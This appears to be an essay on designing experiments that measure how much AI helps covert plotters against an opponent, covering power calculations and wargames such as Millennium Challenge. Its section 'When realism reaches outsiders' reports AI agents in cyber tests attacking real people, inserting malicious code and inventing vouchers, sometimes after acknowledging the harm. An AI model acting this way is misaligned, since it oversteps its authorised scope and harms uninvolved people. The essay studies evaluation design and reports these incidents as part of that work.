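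In early 2023, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games that randomised something close to this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying what experienced national security staff knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games did not vary how well an opponent with AI played, which is what matters for the wardens.

### Secrecy, setbacks and second chances

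The organising team has to hide the room, the hour and the guest list. If the wardens correctly name the room and the hour, the team loses the room and half its bonus. It can try once more elsewhere, but a second exposure ends the game. If the first exposure didn't reduce the bonus, a sensible team would be careless on its first try.

The researchers should record what happened to each first attempt. A reader who thinks real plotters would get no second chance could then count every team that lost its first room as a failure. The result would be approximate, because teams that knew they had only one attempt would presumably have taken fewer risks.

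Teams should also face setbacks that the wardens don't cause. Before the games start, the researchers randomly draw a few from a list of ordinary problems, such as the caterer cancelling, the sound system breaking or the speaker's train running late. At noon on the second day, they also change the orders, for example by moving the party to a different floor. If the teams play in blocks of four, one from each cell, the researchers can give every team in a block the same setbacks at the same hours, so that no cell gets worse setbacks than another.

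### Judges and scores

The organisers will know whether they have AI, and knowing may change what they do. Paskov and colleagues call this an expectancy effect. A team that believes AI makes it safer might take more risks, which could hurt its chances against wardens. Researchers can't easily prevent this effect, but they can keep the judges from knowing which teams have AI.

Researchers can count whether 25 guests turned up, but graders have to decide whether the wardens' half-right guess counts as discovery, or whether a revised plan would work. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing anything that shows which arm of the study the material came from, shuffling its order and using graders who have no other part in the study. They also recommend measuring how well graders agree, and give a correlation above 0.70 as an example of a minimum. Graders may still recognise AI's prose style, so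 they should see a plain list of what each team did rather than the team's own documents. Asking them afterwards to guess which teams had AI would show whether these precautions worked.

The staff who run the game need similar precautions. In wargames, adjudicators decide what happens when players' moves conflict. Tecott warns that they often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want without acknowledging their "thumb on the scale". In the party game, the people who answer the phone as caterers and printers could do the same. They should follow written rules and not know which teams have AI.

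| Score | What the researchers record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the party meets all its requirements at five o'clock | Floor and ceiling effects |
| Time | The hour at which everything is ready | Teams that never finish have no time to record |
| Detection | The hour at which the wardens first name the right room and time | Wardens may get there by guessing often |
| Recovery | Hours from a setback to a workable new plan | Teams that stay hidden have less to recover from |

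Comparing average finishing times can make the wrong arm look faster. If only three teams without AI finish, and all three are fast, their average may beat that of twenty AI teams that include some slow ones. A safer comparison is the share of all teams in each arm that are ready by each hour. Fining wardens for every wrong accusation discourages them from guessing.

Recovery from exposure is harder to compare, because random assignment doesn't determine which teams the wardens expose. Suppose AI helps weaker teams stay hidden. The exposed teams with AI will then tend to be stronger than the exposed teams without it, and comparing their recovery will mix AI's effect with that difference. The change of floor solves this because it affects every team at the same hour, so the researchers can measure recovery from it in all four cells.

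Detection can't show an interaction because it only occurs in the games with wardens. The main outcome has to exist in all four cells, which leaves success, time, or recovery from the common setback. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to choose a single primary outcome before they begin. This is especially important here because three outcomes and two scales would give anyone who wanted an interaction six chances to find one.

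### When the opponent spoils the comparison

A scripted opponent is the easiest to run. In *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, and each planned a response after a hostile state shot down an American aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that its crew of four had died. All three teams that lost a crew planned airstrikes, and they were the only ones that did. The hostile state followed a script. Lin-Greenberg chose this design because it was simpler, but conceded that it was less realistic than having two sides respond to each other.

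That was a reasonable choice for a study of how people react to one event, but it would be a poor one for the party. Wardens who inspect the main hall at noon whatever the organisers do are a fixed obstacle, like a late delivery. They can't follow up a careless email, so a careless team does as well as a careful one, and the results won't show any disadvantage that AI users have in staying hidden. Conditional rules, such as inspecting any room whose booking changes twice, would be better, but the wardens would still miss anything that whoever wrote the rules hadn't thought of.

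If the wardens are so strong that they stop every party, with or without AI, the measured uplift under opposition is zero. This is a floor effect, but a reader may mistake it for an interaction and conclude that opposition cancels the benefit of AI. If the wardens are inattentive and spend the two days on their ordinary bookings, the opposed games are in effect calm ones. The uplift then barely changes, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the benefit of AI survives opposition.

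The results of the teams without AI show whether the wardens are too weak or too strong. If the wardens hardly lower those teams' success rate, or lower it to nearly zero, the researchers will learn little about how opposition changes the effect of AI. The researchers can also plant a standard clue in every opposed game and record how long the wardens take to notice it.

Good wardens are scarce, so the researchers may want each group of them to face several teams. Those teams' results are then no longer independent, because a sharp group of wardens lowers all of them. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between teams that share an opponent. If each opponent faces $m$ teams, all from the same arm, the variance of that arm's average grows by the factor

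$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With seven teams per opponent and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.6, so 70 opposed teams would give only about as much information as 44 independent ones. The remedy is for every group of wardens to face equal numbers of teams with and without AI. The wardens' general ability then affects both arms alike and cancels out of the uplift. The uplift would still vary with how well each group handles AI users in particular.

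Sharing wardens creates two further problems. Wardens learn, which makes the task harder for the sixth team they face than for the first, so the researchers should randomise the order of the arms. And if the wardens face several teams at once, one team's noise can draw them away from another. If teams with AI are noisier, the teams without AI will do better than they would in a building of their own, and the experiment will understate AI's effect. Kelly and colleagues advise randomising at a level that contains such interference. Here that would mean giving all the teams in a session the same access to AI, which would leave far fewer independent units. Playing one team at a time is simpler.

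Organisers may also pass tips to friends in later games. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they deal with this by staggering schedules, issuing restricted laptops, and offering amnesty after the study to participants who admit breaking the rules.

### How many teams it takes

Suppose the primary outcome is a score in points for how much of the party is in place at five o'clock. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of teams' scores within a cell, and $N$ the total number of teams, divided equally among the four cells. Each team has its own opponent or none. The average score of $n$ teams has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and when we subtract one cell's average from another's, their variances add.

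The average uplift, across games with and without wardens, compares half the teams with the other half. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the teams. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent chance (80% power) of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. For this, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away, and a further 0.84 ensures that four estimates in five clear that line. For an average uplift of $0.8\sigma$, and an interaction of half that size, the required numbers of teams are

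$$N_{\text{uplift}} = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2}{0.8}\right)^2 = 49 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 4}{0.4}\right)^2 = 784$$

The second number is 16 times the first because the interaction is half the size of the main effect and has twice the standard error. With the same number of teams, the interaction is therefore only a quarter as many standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of 4 takes 4², or 16, times as many teams. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

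The factor depends on how strongly opposition changes uplift. The table holds average uplift at 0.8 and lists the cases that Gelman distinguished when he explained the argument again in 2023.

| Uplift without opponent | Uplift with opponent | Interaction | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 196 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 49 |

Kelly and colleagues say that testing an interaction takes about 4 times the sample, not 16. That would be right if the interaction were as large as the average uplift, as in the middle row. Gelman considers half that size a reasonable starting assumption for differences between groups of people, such as men and women. Opposition might well produce a larger interaction, but nobody has measured it, and an experiment planned around a large interaction would be too small to detect a moderate one.

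Kelly and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, a p-value below 0.005, which raises the number of teams needed from 784 to about 1,330. They also recommend planning for an average effect of only 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no good earlier evidence. At 0.4, with the usual threshold, detecting the average uplift takes 196 teams, and detecting an interaction half its size takes 3,136.

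With three organisers each, 784 teams would need 2,352 people, or 3,528 if each of the 392 opposed teams had its own three wardens. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000, and those figures are for individuals, not teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports an unusually large wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons, which still had only 580 players. They played in groups of four to six, which makes between 97 and 145 groups, and responded to a written crisis instead of a live opponent.

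A small experiment can still detect a very large effect. Lin-Greenberg thought his seven teams were too few for statistical analysis, but if the kind of aircraft had made no difference, a split this clean would have occurred by chance only 1 time in 35. However, this was the effect of a single factor, and it was nearly total.

Running the four cells with 49 teams would waste effort and could mislead the researchers. If the true interaction were 0.4, the experiment would have about a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. By Gelman's calculation, significant results would also exaggerate the interaction more than threefold on average, to about 1.4. With an average uplift of 0.8, an interaction of that size would mean an uplift of 1.5 without wardens and 0.1 with them. The researchers would conclude that opposition had nearly eliminated the uplift, when the true uplift with wardens was still 0.6.

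### Ways to manage with fewer

The most effective saving is to have each team play twice, once with wardens and once without, in random order. Each team keeps or lacks AI throughout. The researchers compare how much the wardens lower the scores of the two kinds of team, so a team's general ability cancels out. If $r$ is the correlation between a team's two scores, an interaction of 0.4 takes

$$N = 392\,(1-r)$$

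teams. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 196 teams instead of 784, and 392 games.

The drawback is that teams will have learned from their first party by the time they organise the second, and a team that the wardens have just caught will be more careful. The researchers would also need two equally difficult parties. Randomising the order corrects for the learning if both arms learn equally. If AI teams learn more from being caught, perhaps because the AI helps them work out what gave them away, the estimate will be biased. Analysing the first games separately would provide a rough check. Having each team play with AI and then without it would be riskier, since people can't forget a plan that AI has taught them.

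A score with many possible values also reduces the number of teams needed, and the figure of 784 already assumes one. If scores follow a bell curve and the researchers record only whether each team beat the median, they need roughly 57 per cent more teams, or about 1,230. If they record only a success that one team in ten achieves, they need nearly three times the original 784. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that measuring each part of a complex task preserves information in the same way.

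But points for partial progress may not reflect what matters. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the AI arm did better than the comparison arm on nearly every intermediate step, yet no more of its members finished the core tasks. The researchers should therefore report success rates as well, even if these are too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

AI agents could replace some of the people. As wardens, they would cost a few dollars a game and could play hundreds of games under identical conditions, without boredom affecting their play. However, 392 games against copies of one model test only one opponent, and the result may not hold for any other. The model might also be unusually good at predicting organisers who take advice from the same model. Using several different models, with some human wardens as a check, would be more convincing.

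Games in which AI agents replace the organisers could show how opposition affects AI working alone, but, like the tests on cyber ranges, they couldn't measure uplift. They would be most useful before the main experiment, when a few hundred games between agents could reveal floor and ceiling effects, loopholes in the rules, and the stage at which the wardens do the most damage.

The researchers could then test only that stage. Suppose the wardens catch most teams while the teams are inviting guests. A half-day game about invitations would cost much less than a two-day party, and the interaction might be larger because other stages wouldn't dilute it. If AI's uplift at that stage were 0.8 without wardens and zero with them, 196 teams would be enough, even with one game each. But the result would cover only invitations, and applying it to the whole party would probably overstate the interaction,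 since the researchers had picked the stage where they expected it to be largest.

Several of these savings can be combined. A hundred teams of three could each play twice, with groups of human wardens who each faced two teams with AI and two without. If a team's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated interaction would have a margin of error of about 0.4. If opposition eliminated an uplift of 0.8, the experiment would almost certainly detect the effect. If opposition only halved the uplift, the chance of detection would be about even. With 25 groups of three wardens, the experiment would need 375 people, which is more than three times the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed but well below the number in some of them.

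## What exercises with opponents can and cannot reproduce

The party game is based on the idea that an experiment is a better guide to contested operations when it includes an opponent. Armed forces have run exercises with opponents for decades, and the record of those exercises can be used to test that idea. How good a guide an exercise is depends largely on what the organisers let the opponent do.

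### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live events. It was meant to assess rapid decisive operations, a concept that relied on better information to defeat an enemy quickly. In a scenario set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced Red, a regional commander played by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper. His declassified *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) gives a detailed account of the game, though he was a party to the dispute that followed.

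Red expected an attack because Blue had issued an ultimatum, Red's two attempts to open talks had failed, and more amphibious ships were arriving. Red rehearsed a strike with about two thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and Blue didn't react. So Red struck first. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* describes how Red used cruise missiles, fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft to overwhelm the radar of a 16-ship fleet and sink the fleet in a day.

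Red had also hidden its preparations from Blue's electronic surveillance, using couriers for its most sensitive messages and light signals from control towers to aircraft. The organizers had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's communications network, Red would switch to phones that Blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings. If they had kept it, the game would have exaggerated how useful Blue's technology was, and readers of the results would not have known why.

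A retired naval officer assessed the damage to the fleet. When it emerged that a software fault had stopped some of Blue's defences from shooting at air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But the controllers ruled that four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships that Blue needed to carry on.

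General Peter Pace defended the restart. In remarks quoted on the web page *Millennium Challenge*, he rightly pointed out that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 or be revived and provide 13 more days of experiment. OODA Loop reports that Van Riper himself had expected a reset because he had played in many such games. A reset does not harm the evidence if the organisers still report the first outcome as a result.

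The constraints on Red did more damage than the reset. Red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the organisers were short of staff. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, because Blue hadn't cleared the way for its landings and the simulation had to match live events. Controllers told Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn off whatever survived. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, controllers gave Blue his location every day until a raid killed him as scheduled.

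Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the exercise director, replied that Van Riper was constrained in some parts and free in others. He may be right, but the constraints fell on the parts that decided who won. In its own post-mortem, also quoted in *Millennium Challenge*, the command concedes that the scripting "ensured a Blue team operational victory". This was defensible for training, since paratroopers learn little if their landing is called off, but the later part of the game was close to worthless as a test of the concept. Van Riper was angriest that the command was then passing a concept to operational forces although no real experiment had validated it, according to an interview with him reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025).

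The controllers of Millennium Challenge also decided whether outsiders took sides and whether soldiers fought, which are the main uncertainties in a seizure of power. Six neighbouring states came out in support of Blue almost overnight, with no visible diplomacy. Later, when Blue had too few forces to capture four disputed islands, the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender.

### The National Training Center and Locked Shields

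The US Army's National Training Center, in the Mojave Desert, gives the opponent more freedom. Since the early 1980s, visiting units have fought a resident opposing force there over real ground, using lasers to register hits. Much of the friction is real because vehicles break down, crews go without sleep and messages don't arrive. The organisers still choose the missions, the boundaries and the dates. The resident force knows the ground and has a reputation for beating most visiting units.

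No public study appears to compare units' results at the centre with their later results in combat. The usual evidence for this kind of training comes from the air war over Vietnam. In 1969 the US Navy began sending pilots to practise against realistic opponents, and its ratio of enemy aircraft shot down to its own losses rose from about 2 to about 12, while the Air Force's ratio stayed near 2. Other things may have changed too, but this is decent evidence that practising against an opponent makes people better at fighting one. An uplift experiment, however, needs scores in the exercise to predict results outside it, and the Navy's ratio is not evidence that they do.

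In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle used a computer re-creation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War to ask what would have happened if the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes. He concluded that American technology had been so decisive because the enemy was unskilled. The benefit of AI might also depend on the opponent's skill. If so, an experiment with opponents of only one skill level, however realistic, would misestimate the uplift against weaker or stronger ones.

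In Locked Shields, an exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has run every year since 2010, national teams defend a fictional country's computer systems against live attacks. They must also keep services running and handle legal questions and the press. The exercise reproduces time pressure and the conflict between security and service. But the attackers plan their campaign in advance and try to treat every team alike so that the scores are comparable. A more realistic attacker would do everything possible to exploit one team's mistakes.

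Designers of an uplift experiment face the same choice. Letting attackers press harder wherever they find a weakness makes the results better reflect the effect of a live opponent, but also makes them vary more from game to game. As with the desert exercises, there seems to be no public comparison between teams' scores and how well the same defenders later coped with real attacks. So none of the three cases seems to have a published test of whether the results predict real-world performance.

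### Prison, betrayal and months of hiding

Exercises cannot reproduce some pressures, even when the opponent is free to act as it chooses. Participants know that they will go home safely afterwards, and no ethics committee would approve a study that put them in real danger. Organisers can use substitutes for these pressures, but none reproduces them fully.

| Pressure | Possible substitute | What it leaves out | Why AI's benefit might depend on it |
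|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or death | Losing a bonus or leaving the game | Fear, and the people who give up because of it | Frightened people may choose plans on which AI helps more, or less |
| Betrayal | A set chance that a contact informs the opponent | Suspicion among friends after a leak | AI that replaces accomplices leaves fewer people to suspect |
| Doubts about legitimacy | Role-players whom the team has to win over | Belief, since a role-player loses nothing by obeying or refusing | AI might make some people's consent unnecessary, or put others off |
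| Months of concealment | Secrecy rules for days or weeks | Exhaustion, boredom and strain on families | AI doesn't tire, but the record of its use keeps growing |

Exercises can produce some secrecy and distrust between allies without real danger. Van Riper kept his plans from the ambassador who was playing Red's supreme leader, and suspected that the ambassador was hiding something too. After the game, he read the ambassador's notes and found that he was right. Neither man had much to lose, but their roles were enough to make them conceal things from an ally. This is some reason to expect secrecy rules to produce realistic behaviour between people who know they are playing. It is much weaker evidence of how the same people would behave after six months of secrecy, with the police visiting a neighbour.

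### Copying only what interacts with AI

A defender of exercises can answer that they only need to reproduce the conditions that change how much AI helps. If fear lowered scores equally for teams with and without AI, for example, the uplift would stay the same.

This is correct in principle, but it is hard to know which conditions those are. A condition can change the uplift without changing how well the AI works on any given plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold plan succeeds 40 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent with it, while a cautious plan succeeds 20 per cent of the time without AI and 40 per cent with it. In a game, where failure has few consequences, every team picks the bold plan, and the researchers measure an uplift of 10 points. Real plotters who fear prison might all pick the cautious plan, for which the uplift is 20 points. Their fear would raise the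 uplift by changing which plan they use the AI for.

The researchers can deal with this without frightening anyone by assigning some teams to each plan and reporting the uplift for both. Readers can then weight the two results by how often real plotters probably choose each plan. Memoirs and captured documents, like those Shapiro used, contain some evidence about such choices. The reply therefore largely holds for fear, as long as fear affects results through choices that researchers can identify. If fear also makes people misread what the AI tells them, assigning the plans won't correct for that.

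The reply fails for legitimacy, because AI may help by replacing people who could refuse to take part, and an exercise can't reproduce how often they would really refuse. Imagine a plot that needs the consent of three officers, and AI that can do the work of two of them. If the organisers instruct each role-player to refuse half the time, the plot gets the consent it needs in 12.5% of games without AI and 50% with it, a ratio of 4. If each officer refuses only 10% of the time, the figures are 73% and 90%, a ratio of 1.2. The exercise can't show which ratio is closer to the truth, because the organisers chose the refusal rate. Letting the role-players decide for themselves would be better, but people may choose differently in a game than they would in a real plot.

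Exercises can only partly reproduce the effects of months of concealment. A longer study could show how records and small mistakes accumulate, and researchers could extrapolate from a few weeks of data. Exhaustion and quarrels are harder to extrapolate, because a group may cope well for months and then stop working together.

The reply is therefore stronger for some actors than for others. A good exercise could reproduce most of what matters in a company insider's computer work, and a fair amount of an outside group's logistics. Success for a head of state or a general depends mainly on whether others obey, and an exercise can leave that open even if everything else in it is realistic.

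### When realism reaches outsiders

Making an exercise more realistic can also endanger people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks by having seven AI models attack them in a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet.

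Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

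AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. Some of the year's other incidents had accidental causes. Anthropic reports four in which an evaluation that was supposed to be offline was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI describes a case in which the model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with a fictional target. Better configuration would prevent accidents like these, but AISI's problem is harder because the access that made its test realistic also made it dangerous.

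In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope, which may have pushed it outside that scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs also went out of scope when they had all the instructions they needed. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the 10 in 122 can't serve as an estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. In a randomised experiment, leaving such material online would let one team's AI help another's.

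Telling an AI agent that someone is outside the exercise may not stop it from attacking them. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before. Sometimes it acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, and sometimes it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A human participant who learns that they are on the phone to a real business will normally stop. A team using agents like this one would need technical limits as well as rules.

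AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests while they run and reviewed how it designs them, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes seem right, but they limit what the tests can measure. If agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, a list of approved sites restores most of what they lost. But a real attacker's AI could also deceive strangers, which is impossible in a closed test, so the test may understate what AI adds.

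Researchers can avoid this by simulating the outsiders. In September, AISI reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on a software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations put no real project at risk, but the researchers had to decide how the simulated people and systems would respond, which brings back the problem with the officers. A simulation overstates the danger from the AI if a simulated maintainer approves everything, and hides it if the maintainer approves nothing.

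### Checking an exercise against real events

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task in a test establishes a lower bound on an AI system's capabilities, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A live opponent doesn't remove that uncertainty, because a team that beats one group of wardens might not beat another.

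Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by using exercises to make predictions and publishing them before the outcome is known. They could test the predictions on authorised network break-ins, since waiting for a coup to test them would be unethical. Many organisations hire professionals to attempt these break-ins without warning the security staff, so the attackers face real defenders and real consequences for carelessness. Researchers could forecast how many attempts will succeed, once from an experiment without an opponent and once from an experiment with one, and see which forecast was more accurate.

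The Brier score is a common way to compare forecasts. It averages the squared gap between the forecast probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. Suppose the calm experiment predicts an 80 per cent chance of success for each attack and the opposed experiment predicts 40 per cent. If 4 attacks out of 10 succeed, the calm forecast scores 0.40 and the opposed forecast 0.24, so adding an opponent improved the prediction. If 8 succeed, the scores are 0.16 and 0.32, and adding an opponent made it worse. Ten attacks are too few to show reliably which forecast is better. The test also checks only the success rate, so testing uplift would require separate forecasts for professionals with AI and professionals without it. Still, it would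 directly test whether an opponent restores validity, at far lower cost than Millennium Challenge.

Documented incidents are another check, and are particularly good for revealing what an exercise left out. AISI hadn't expected agents to use their internet access against real people until some did. The incident is now in the AI Incident Database's public collection *Supply chains*, where designers of later exercises can find it.

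Known incidents are a poor source of success rates because they aren't a fair sample. Suppose 10 of 100 groups without AI succeed at a task, and 20 of 100 groups with AI do, so the true ratio of success rates is 2. Every success becomes public, but failures become public only if someone notices them. The table shows what a researcher would see if half of the failures without AI became public.

| Failures with AI that become known (all numbers invented) | Apparent success without AI | Apparent success with AI | Apparent ratio |
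|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 of 55 | 20 of 60 | 1.8 |
| 25 per cent, because AI helps groups hide | 10 of 55 | 20 of 40 | 2.8 |
| 75 per cent, because AI providers report them | 10 of 55 | 20 of 80 | 1.4 |

The bias can go either way, and even equal reporting of failures doesn't give the true ratio. In espionage, successes may stay hidden instead, which would distort the figures differently.

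Records of coups have a similar gap. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. It includes only overt attempts, so that success rate leaves out plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped early. An exercise in which most teams are caught while still recruiting might therefore be accurate, even if it looks far too pessimistic by comparison.

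Governments could narrow the gap by publishing how many plots they stop, what stage each had reached and whether the plotters used AI. Data on plots without AI matter as much as data on plots with it, because a database of only AI incidents has no control group.
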